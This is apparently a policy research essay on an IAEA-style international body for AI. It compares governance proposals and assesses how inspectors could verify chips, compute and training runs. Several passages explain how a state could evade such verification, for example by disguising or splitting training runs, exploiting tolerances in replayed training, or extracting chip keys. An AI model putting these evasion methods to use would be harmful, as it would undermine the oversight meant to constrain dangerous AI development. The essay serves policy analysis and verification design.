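The first premise applies the nuclear argument about incentives to AI, and the model's results depend heavily on it. The United Nations has warned that the harmful effects of decisions about AI are likely to be global. If so, *s* could be much smaller for some AI failures than it was for Chernobyl, and even a careful national regulator would accept far too much risk if it counted only its own country's losses.

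The incentive argument is more convincing for deliberate acts by states. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of a nation that instructs an AI system to develop new biological weapons. As with diversion, the government is the suspect, so its own regulator would be a poor safeguard.

The second premise was easy to satisfy in the nuclear case, where inspectors mainly measure material. It would be harder to satisfy if an AI agreement banned models with particular dangerous abilities, since inspectors would have to test what a model can do. According to Rost, such tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost adds that inspectors must be as capable as the people they inspect to verify an AI system's capabilities, but not to verify nuclear material.

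Critics have mostly attacked the third premise. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023) argues that methods like the IAEA's would not work because AI is intangible and difficult to contain, especially as open-source models spread. This is a serious objection to tracking copies of a finished model, but a weaker one to inspecting the chips and data centres that developers use to train the largest models, because those are physical objects.

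*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) objects that AI is useful in many more sectors than nuclear technology. This makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy too, since inspectors might have to enter data centres that also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces. States accepted nuclear inspection partly because suppliers offered reactors and fuel in return, so an AI agreement would probably need to offer them something of similar value.

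The fourth premise has the weakest support from nuclear history. Most national regulators have avoided a disaster, but the Soviet and Japanese authorities did not. Countries that left AI safety to national regulators would therefore need evidence that those regulators were competent.

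## Proposals for an international AI body limited to security verification

Suppose a company wants to train a very large AI model. Its national regulator has approved the plan, but a foreign government fears the company will lose control of the model. An international body limited to security verification would check whether the company had declared the training run, kept within any agreed limits and protected the model weights. If it had, the body could not overrule the regulator or even examine the reasons for its approval.

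Four detailed proposals divide the work between an international body and states, but none limits the international body entirely to security verification. The closest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. Under this agreement, inspectors would check chips and training runs against numerical limits, but they could also stop some runs that worried them.

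The other three proposals make safety an international subject. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states whose AI regulation meets shared standards. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an agency that would both set standards and inspect data centres. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an international body that would issue safety standards for states to put into national law. Under all three, national regulators would still deal with the companies, as in the nuclear division of labour, but the international body would help decide what counts as safe.

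| Proposal | What the international body would check | Its part in safety rules | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards, for comparison | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | None | Licensing and regulating reactors |
| Trager and colleagues | Whether each state regulates civilian AI to a shared standard | Sets the standards and judges the regulators | Regulating companies; all military and intelligence AI |
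| Belfield | Whether developers and data centres follow shared standards | Sets the standards and may later run tests | Approving training runs and releases |
| O'Keefe | Whether states apply shared safety standards | Issues the standards and evaluates states | Writing and enforcing national law; all less dangerous AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and restricted research | Adjusts the limits, tests models, approves and pauses some runs | Enforcing the limits at home; regulating whatever the limits allow |

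### Certifying regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization. A few states could start it by agreeing on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. The organisation would then check whether each state's rules met those standards and whether the state enforced them. It would certify jurisdictions rather than assess companies or individual AI projects. The approach follows that of international bodies for aviation and shipping, and of the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates how well countries fight money laundering.

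In the example above, the organisation could examine the regulator but not the model. The foreign government might argue that only an incompetent regulator would have approved the project. Even if the organisation agreed and withdrew the state's certificate, the company might have finished training by then.

Losing certification could be expensive for a state. Under the regime that Trager, Kreps and Harack propose in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, certified states would commit to banning imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and might also have to stop selling those states specialised chips. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no such penalty, so the proposal looks like nuclear safety governance with trade sanctions added.

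Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme that has very little in common with safeguards. They exclude AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect these systems to need a different approach. A state could therefore train a dangerous model for its intelligence service and keep its certificate.

The import ban would probably work best against small countries that depend on trade. If the United States were to lose its certificate, its trading partners would have to block a large share of American software and electronics, so they would be very tempted to let it keep the certificate. The threat is therefore weakest against the countries that train the largest models. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an AI system had helped design an ordinary machine part.

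### Safety standards under the name of safeguards

Belfield describes four institutions. The first is national regulation of frontier AI. A company planning a training run of more than about 10²⁶ FLOP would have to notify its government, and later submit a risk assessment. Regulators might eventually have to approve both the training run and the release of the model.

An International AI Agency would bring these national systems into line with one another. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the agency's standards. The remaining institution, a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies, would train frontier models itself.

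The agency's standards would go well beyond security. They could cover acceptable levels of risk, the tests developers run after training, and *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They would also cover protection against theft, the only one of these topics that belongs to security verification. At first the agency would compare what companies had published with what they had promised. Later it could monitor chips remotely and send auditors into data centres.

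Belfield calls all these standards "safeguards" and writes that shared methods for evaluating models would be "highly similar to IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". But IAEA safeguards do not assess nuclear safety, which is regulated nationally. Belfield's design would have international inspectors assess the safety of AI. That may be a good idea, but the IAEA's record is not evidence that states would accept it, since they refused compulsory safety reviews even after Fukushima.

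In the example, the agency might find that the company's risk assessment fell below the international standard. The company's country could then lose access to new chips. Belfield thinks this would be a serious penalty because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is soon out of date. Because the agency would look at companies and facilities as well as regulators, it would have more influence over the approved project than Trager's organisation would. Belfield thinks the two designs differ in degree.

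States could run the chip agreement by itself as a fairly narrow security measure. They would register each advanced chip, record who held it and audit a random selection, without assessing whether any particular model was safe. Belfield would instead make access to chips depend on the whole set of standards, so a state could lose its supply because of weak safety testing even if every chip was accounted for.

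Belfield also expects the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage. This would limit its value for security verification. It would mainly reassure allies about one another, because it would have no access to data centres in China, the country its members would be most worried about. The IAEA, by contrast, included the Soviet Union from the beginning.

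O'Keefe expects governments to protect their sovereignty, so an international regulator that they trusted with their AI industries "seems out of reach". O'Keefe therefore proposes that states do the regulating, guided by international standards that do not bind them directly. Members would promise to apply the standards at home, share the benefits of AI, and keep dangerous systems and advanced chips from countries outside the agreement.

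The standards would cover only global catastrophes. Developers would test new models for dangerous capabilities, and models without them would remain a matter for national policy. Trager and colleagues have a wider range of harms in mind, from algorithmic bias to long-term threats to security. The standards would still cover accidents, since O'Keefe is worried about people losing control of AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

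O'Keefe would check compliance through evaluations by the international body's own experts and by other members, and through the intelligence and diplomacy of powerful states. A state that fell short could be expelled and lose advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe notes that the IAEA uses both expert inspection and peer evaluation. But as with Belfield's agency, the precedent for compulsory inspection comes from nuclear safeguards, not nuclear safety.

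O'Keefe writes that the plan probably works best if private companies do most of the development and states regulate them rigorously and in good faith. Nuclear safeguards are designed on the opposite assumption about the state. If a government trained its own frontier models, or favoured a national champion for military reasons, it would be regulating itself. Benefit-sharing could make this worse, because a state might accept chips or model weights under the agreement, then withdraw and keep them.

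### A limit that inspectors could measure

MIRI's draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make such a system safe. If they are right, it matters little whether national or international bodies assess safety, because neither could do it. They therefore propose a halt that might last for decades.

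The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join it. The rules for a new training run would depend mainly on how much computing it used:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would have to prohibit the run.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states would also have to ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

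These limits are very low. Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is 100 times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using current AI systems but could not train new ones on that scale.

In the example, the company's project would be illegal whatever its regulator thought. Inspectors would only have to establish that the run exceeded the limit, so this part of the draft is security verification, like nuclear safeguards.

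The rest of the draft depends on what an AI system might become capable of, so inspectors would need more judgement and could not rely on counting FLOP. For a run between the two thresholds, the developer would report its code, data and expected computing, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. An international technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. It could also approve special runs for medical or safety purposes, and would help decide which research might lead toward superintelligence.

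Another difficulty is that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the amount needed halved each year. After five years, a legal training run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. MIRI proposes to restrict research on more efficient training and to let the technical body test new models and lower the thresholds. The IAEA does not have this problem with plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like that rate.

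A mandate can be narrow in what inspectors have to judge or in how much power states give up. The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP is narrow only in the first sense. It would take away governments' right to approve frontier models, which the other three proposals mostly leave in national hands. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the US lead in AI and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also combined a moratorium on dangerous AI development with principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

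### Designs that openly include safety

OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for an international oversight body similar to the IAEA, as Hatz notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an authority for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment. Individual countries would still decide some questions, such as what an AI system may say.

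This authority could have stopped the project in the example on safety grounds, a power the IAEA does not have over reactors. OpenAI's proposal is closer to an international version of a national nuclear regulator, and comparing it to the IAEA makes it sound more modest than it is.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, suggests a platform under the United Nations with a mandate from the General Assembly. The platform would set standards and oversee how states applied them, and conventions could gradually make compliance a legal duty. The paper separately recommends international monitoring of high-risk models, including assessments of what they can do and how people might misuse them.

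The report cites several models for the platform, including aviation standards, the UN's climate science panel and the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Some of these would give the platform far more authority than others, and peer review would be too weak for one with oversight powers. The report also credits international nuclear *safety* with "rigorous inspections", but it cites the NPT for them, so it confuses safety with safeguards.

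Belfield also mistakenly treats nuclear safety and safeguards as one system. This matters for the argument about AI because governments have repeatedly rejected international safety inspection, and combining the two makes such inspection look like an idea that nuclear energy has tested successfully for decades.

Belfield and O'Keefe would cut off a state's supply of chips if it broke the rules, whereas the conference's report criticises export controls and technological blockades for damaging international cooperation. Shared safety standards seem to have wider support than this penalty. However, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the conference's programme and was one of Trager's co-authors, so the agreement between the conference's design and Trager's is weaker evidence of a consensus than it would otherwise be.

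### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear energy or arms control. They cover four subjects: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. Works on international institutions often discuss the IAEA. Works on domestic safety draw on agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and on other industries such as aviation.

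The last two subjects roughly match the two halves of nuclear governance, but Hatz does not include the division between those halves among the lessons drawn from the literature. Researchers have evidently borrowed from each half without paying much attention to why they are separate, which may help explain why so many proposals combine inspection with safety standards.

Hatz reports two objections to an IAEA for AI besides the familiar ones about software and private industry: the technology changes faster than institutions can, and governments disagree about the risks. Many researchers conclude that it would be a mistake to copy any single existing institution, and some suggest combining features of several. Baker (2023), one of the works reviewed, is more optimistic and argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware such as chips.

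Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between states. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted nuclear deterrence theory to suggest that countries might refrain from racing to superintelligence if rivals could sabotage their projects. The comparison can also warn against mistakes and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The 1946 US plan for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities is an example of both. It failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, but some researchers cite it to show that governments once considered giving up a great deal of control.

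This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but a weak argument for any particular institution. If a nuclear policy that would fail for AI counts as a useful lesson, almost any comparison is useful. Hatz also selected works that explicitly drew on the nuclear field, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or making recommendations. The review therefore describes how supporters and careful critics use the comparison, but it cannot show that nuclear energy is a better guide to AI than aviation or finance.

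### The case for a narrow mandate

A narrow mandate should be easier for governments to accept. O'Keefe's point about sovereignty applies more strongly to a body that can reject a country's best AI system than to one that counts its chips. A narrow body would also need less agreement about risk. Two governments that disagree about whether a model could escape human control might still each want to know if the other was training one in secret.

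A body limited to security verification would also expose fewer secrets. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that data-centre inspectors could avoid a similar fight by examining only a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Safety assessors need much more access, because they have to test the model itself and may want its weights, which are the company's most valuable asset.

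Jeffrey Ding's study of US nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz summarises, supports this argument. Ding found that sharing complex safety and security technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Even narrow inspection would reveal some information, though, and a complete register of a country's data centres might be very useful to an enemy planning to attack them.

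Countries could also keep different rules. Governments disagree about bias, privacy and political speech, and they would not have to settle these disputes before agreeing to count chips. One country could approve a medical system that another prohibited. But a government could also use lax rules to attract companies, which worries both O'Keefe and Belfield. A body limited to security verification could do little to prevent this as long as the companies declared what they were doing.

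The most serious objection is that a narrow body may miss the main risk. Scher and colleagues worry most about AI systems capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. A company could declare every chip, protect its weights perfectly, and still build such a system by accident, and inspectors would find no violation. Inspections might even make matters worse if other governments mistook a clean security report for evidence that the system was safe.

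How much this matters depends on the limits that inspectors verify. If states ban all training above a low threshold, as MIRI proposes, enforcing the ban prevents secret projects and also accidents with large new models. If states allow any training run that a company declares, inspectors will catch only undeclared runs. A body can therefore reduce the risk of accidents without assessing safety if states have already agreed on a strict enough limit. But such a limit would make the body much harder for states to accept, which removes much of the advantage of a narrow mandate.

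A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the choice between a narrow body and a broad one. Let *a* be the share of the total expected harm that comes from accidents in declared, permitted systems. A narrow body can reduce only the remaining share, 1 − *a*, while a broad body can reduce all of it. Suppose both bodies remove the same fraction of the harm they cover, and that states create the narrow one with probability *q* and the broad one with probability *r*. Working for the narrow body is then the better choice if

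*q*(1 − *a*) > *r*

If accidents account for 20% of the expected harm, the narrow body is the better choice when it is more than 1.25 times as likely to be created as the broad one. The threshold rises to four times if accidents account for 75% of the harm, and to ten times if they account for 90%. If the narrow body had a 40% chance of being created and the broad one a 15% chance, the narrow one would be the better choice as long as accidents made up less than 62.5% of the harm.

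People may therefore disagree about the mandate because they disagree about *a*, even if they agree about the politics. Someone who mainly fears that governments will secretly build AI weapons should usually prefer the narrow body. Someone who shares MIRI's fears should prefer it only if a broad body is almost hopeless or the narrow one would enforce a strict limit.

The assumption that both bodies would be equally effective probably underrates the narrow one. Inspectors with a single measurable task may do it better than inspectors who also have to settle arguments about safety. The calculation also treats the two bodies as alternatives, although states might create a narrow one and expand it later. Belfield is encouraged by the IAEA's early safeguards, which covered only research reactors and small power reactors but became much more extensive over time.

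However, that growth never extended beyond safeguards to safety. An AI body that began by counting chips might likewise become very good at it and, decades later, still have no say over the models that companies train on those chips.

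## What an AI inspectorate could count and check

An AI inspectorate could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. But chips are only a means of making model weights, which anyone with access can copy. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because the plutonium they count is itself dangerous. The usefulness of counting chips depends largely on how closely the amount of computing is tied to what a model can do.

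### Five things to count

Fissile material suits inspection because it is scarce, detectable and impossible to copy, and because a roughly known amount is enough for a weapon. No candidate for inspection in AI has all of these properties.

| Candidate | Scarce | Visible | Copyable | Tied to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, for comparison | Yes | Yes, with detectors | No | Directly |
| Advanced chips | Yes, few factories make them | On site, but hard to find once hidden | No | Loosely, depending on their use |
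| Data centres | Large ones are | Large ones are | No | Loosely |
| Computing time | Yes, chips limit it | Only through records and sensors | No | Loosely, and less each year |
| Training runs | Very large ones are | Only from inside, and developers can split them | The result is | Fairly closely |
| Model weights | No | Hardly | Yes | Most directly |

Chips are the best candidate for an AI inspectorate to count and check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced chips in 2023. But unlike plutonium, chips give off no radiation that could reveal them at a border.

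Data centres are bigger, but there are tens of thousands of them worldwide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that satellite images could show which ones hold AI chips. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward. They think a search for secret data centres might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

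A limit in FLOP applies to computation, which leaves no material that inspectors can weigh afterward. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium account can measure the store again, but to check last month's computing they have to rely on records or on sensors that were running at the time.

Training runs are closer to the danger because they create a model's abilities, but a developer can disguise them. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory have been passed off as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. A model can also gain abilities after the main run, through further training or by computing for longer before it answers.

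Other inputs to AI are even less suitable, because data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore bases its system on *compute accounting*, in which inspectors try to match all large-scale use of AI chips to permitted work.

### How inspectors would check

Baker and colleagues divide the job into four questions:

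- Did developers describe their declared work accurately?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did anyone use a declared data centre for undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever violation inspectors were least likely to detect, so answering three of the questions very well achieves little if inspectors neglect the fourth. The question about compliance may require inspectors to judge a model's safety, depending on the rules, while the others are mostly about facts.

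A chip registry would help inspectors search for hidden data centres. Owners would report each chip's identity and location, and inspectors would check a random sample and install cameras to watch the racks between visits. If a state had removed 1,000 chips from a centre that declared 100,000, the IAEA's sampling formula shows that inspectors would need to check only about 300 for a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. They would also have to make sure that nobody had replaced the missing chips with dummies.

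The initial inventory is harder. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist, and they know of no central effort to track them. A state that left 1,000 older chips off its first declaration would have much the same advantage that Iraq had before 1991.

Chips could also confirm their location remotely. A server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

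More ambitiously, chips could record their own work. *Secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved software, could force the chip to keep a signed log. This would give inspectors the most detailed view, but the state under inspection would hold the chips and might have made them. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' security features. Some hardware flaws can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

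Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by attaching their own devices. A *network tap* copies a sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. In one test that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could make training look like ordinary use by running, for example, 20% slower, which it could easily tolerate.

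They consider a physical limit more promising. Operators would connect chips in groups of perhaps 128, with only slow links to the outside. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates constantly, whereas a model answering questions in text sends and receives very little. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limit might prevent some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train over slow links. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (learned numbers) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

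Inspectors could check whether a declared training run took place by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights and see whether it led to the next copy. If the developer had invented 10% of the intervals, checking 30 would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

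This calculation assumes that repeating the declared work always exposes a fabrication. But chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a developer might design data or code to exploit that tolerance. Both sides would also need to trust the computers used for the repeat, because they would handle the developer's weights. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared work happened, and inspectors would still need to know what else the chips had done.

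Staff are another source of evidence. They might report a violation or give it away in an interview, and national intelligence agencies might also learn of it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one did. With only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, and a government planning to cheat would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Personnel checks will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

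### Balancing the accounts for computing time

Inspectors would bring these measurements together in a calculation that resembles the one for missing plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours the verified work needed

The first quantity is fairly easy to calculate. For example, 100 chips running for a day provide 2,400 chip-hours. The second depends on how efficiently engineers use the chips. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

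Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors believe that each of its chips can deliver at most 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. They would expect the run to take at least 69 million chip-hours. If the developer's engineers have secretly reached 5 × 10¹⁴, the run took only about 56 million. The developer can use the remaining 14 million for 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training, and the inspectors' accounts will still balance.

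Inspectors can guard against this by assuming a higher speed, but then an honest developer with mediocre engineers will appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking whether the chips' power use over time fits the declared work, since a new method might change the pattern.

Small percentage errors matter a lot at large sites, as they do at reprocessing plants. Suppose the accounts for 100,000 chips had a standard deviation of 1%, the value the IAEA expects for plutonium. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest hidden use that inspectors could detect with 95% probability would be 3.3% of the year's computing, equivalent to 3,300 chips. Those chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. An error of 1% is probably optimistic, given how much utilisation varies.

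### A significant quantity that shrinks

Suppose governments chose 10²⁶ FLOP as the AI equivalent of a significant quantity. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

A secret project with 1,000 undeclared chips would take 100 times as long, or about 7.9 years. An inspectorate that could find all but 1,000 of a country's chips would seem to be doing very well.

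However, better algorithms would shrink this margin and weaken MIRI's limits too. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. The same 1,000 chips could then train it in about 321 days.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time for 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish within a year |
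|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 321 days | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days | 290 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 36 days | 98 |

The project would finish sooner if it waited two years for better methods. It would then finish 2.9 years from now, compared with 7.9 years if it started today with today's methods. Inspectors therefore have less than three years to find the chips. Declared data centres would also become a problem. In two years, the 3,300 chips' worth of computing that could escape notice at the large site would be enough to train almost four of these models a year.

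The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the requirement halved each year instead, the 1,000 chips would need about two years to meet the requirement as it stood two years later. If it fell tenfold a year, they would need 29 days. Ansari cites one researcher who thinks that recent efficient reasoning models have already made the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "structurally obsolete". But a secret project benefits only from methods it can discover, read about or steal, and leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret. Faster chips would shorten all these times.

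A fixed limit in FLOP therefore stops corresponding to the same ability within a few years. Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but after four years they would be looking for groups of about 100 chips and inspecting many universities and ordinary businesses. MIRI's low limits would delay this. At the speed assumed here, the 16 chips its draft leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but that margin would shrink at the same rate unless the draft's restrictions on research slowed the improvement.

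Alternatively, the limit could rise with the size of the largest training runs while older abilities spread. Ansari reports that the computing used for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. Baker and colleagues favour something like a rising limit because they think it is probably impossible to keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. Inspectors would watch the newest models, and governments would prepare defences before others could build equivalent ones. This would provide early warning, a more modest goal than the IAEA's goal of non-proliferation.

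### What is ready and what is not

The most mature methods are also the most familiar ones.

| Method | Readiness | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and counts on site | Feasible now, with access | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Ready, but of uncertain reliability | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for coarse detection (Ansari) | Longer to identify AI work reliably |
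| Remote location checks | Feasible, but keys may be insecure | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Early design | 1–2 years, plus a year to make and fit (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Metering built into new chips | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
| Proof that a declared run took place | Needs research (Ansari) | No firm estimate |

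Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the six together would be highly redundant. But they expect that states could get round the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. An inspectorate that opened soon would rely mostly on people and on counting chips.

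After rating 20 hardware methods, Ansari similarly concludes that the ones a treaty between many countries needs most tend to be the least developed. Metering built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If work had started when Ansari published in April 2026, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari guesses that governments will lose their leverage over chipmaking by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic case.

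These assessments are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues thank both Scher and Thiergart for their comments, and Ansari takes the estimate for metering from earlier work by Onni Aarne and others. Ansari's ratings are also one person's reading of published research, so secret government projects could be further ahead. Still, Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure chip features were at least two years away, and 17 months later Ansari found no working prototype of the main metering designs.

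More money might speed up the research. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the leading family of add-on designs, with another $2–10 million expected for related hardware. More money would do less to shorten the years new chips take to replace old ones. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments in a hurry could instead accept more intrusive inspections, which makes the timetable partly a political choice.

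### Is AI too intangible to inspect?

The Chatham House essay objects that AI is intangible, and the AI Frontiers essay objects that software is not uranium. Mueller, whom Ansari cites, goes further and calls AI computing "just distributed computing". On this view, governments could control it only by controlling computers in general, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

Very few companies can make the chips that the largest models need. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips, Samsung and Intel were the only other producers, and the industry depended on specialised machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could start at a handful of factories and track each new chip from there. In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

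This reply depends on supply staying concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and the experts Ansari cites disagree about how far behind it is. Export controls may also lead the targeted country to build its own factories sooner.

The reply fails more completely once somebody has a copy of the weights. Further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴, which the 1,000 hidden chips could supply in 29 days. Anyone who stole the weights, or downloaded them from a company that had published them, would skip the 7.9 years of training that made the small stockpile look harmless.

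Better hardware security would help only up to a point. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose testing about one in every 1,000 new devices for tampering. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if the attacker had compromised only one, the chance would be 0.1%. They acknowledge that a single device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Plutonium inspectors can tolerate small losses because a few grams are not enough to make a bomb, but a thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights.

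Inspectors would also have little to inspect if a dangerous model could run on a small amount of hardware. A developer can legally train a large model and use it to teach a much smaller one that may keep many of its abilities. The system Baker and colleagues propose covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly because checks on smaller users would be very intrusive. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if it runs at a smaller scale.

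## Can security be verified without assessing safety?

Whether security can be verified without assessing safety depends on the rule being enforced. An inspector can count chips without knowing what anyone trained on them. But governments may also want an international body to enforce rules that depend on what a model can do, and enforcing those rules requires testing the model.

The answer also depends on whether the rules, the evidence or the institutions must be separate. *Rules* are separate if an inspector can decide whether someone has broken one without applying the other. *Evidence* is separate if inspectors can gather what they need for one job without learning what they would need for the other. *Institutions* are separate if different organisations do the two jobs, even if they work from the same facts. For example, a restaurant's tax inspector and hygiene inspector apply different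 rules and work for different employers, but both may ask to see the same delivery invoices.

### Three rules for comparison

If states prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would not need to assess a model's behaviour to verify compliance, though they might find it hard to measure the compute used. A harmless weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would violate the cap, while a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would not.

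States have to judge danger when they choose a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposed thresholds for regulating a training run that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. States also have to revisit the threshold as algorithms improve. One draft treaty would require a review at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, suggest intervals as short as a couple of months. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the threshold would weaken by a factor of three between yearly reviews, but by a factor of only 1.2 between reviews two months apart. States would need a committee to keep assessing danger, but the inspectors would not have to be on it.

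A standard for protecting model weights is harder to separate from safety assessment. Without running the model, auditors can check whether a developer encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and logs each access, and they can hire experts to try to break in. But strong protection is expensive and slows research, so states would probably not require it for every model. Somebody has to decide which weights need it, and that depends on what a thief could do with them.

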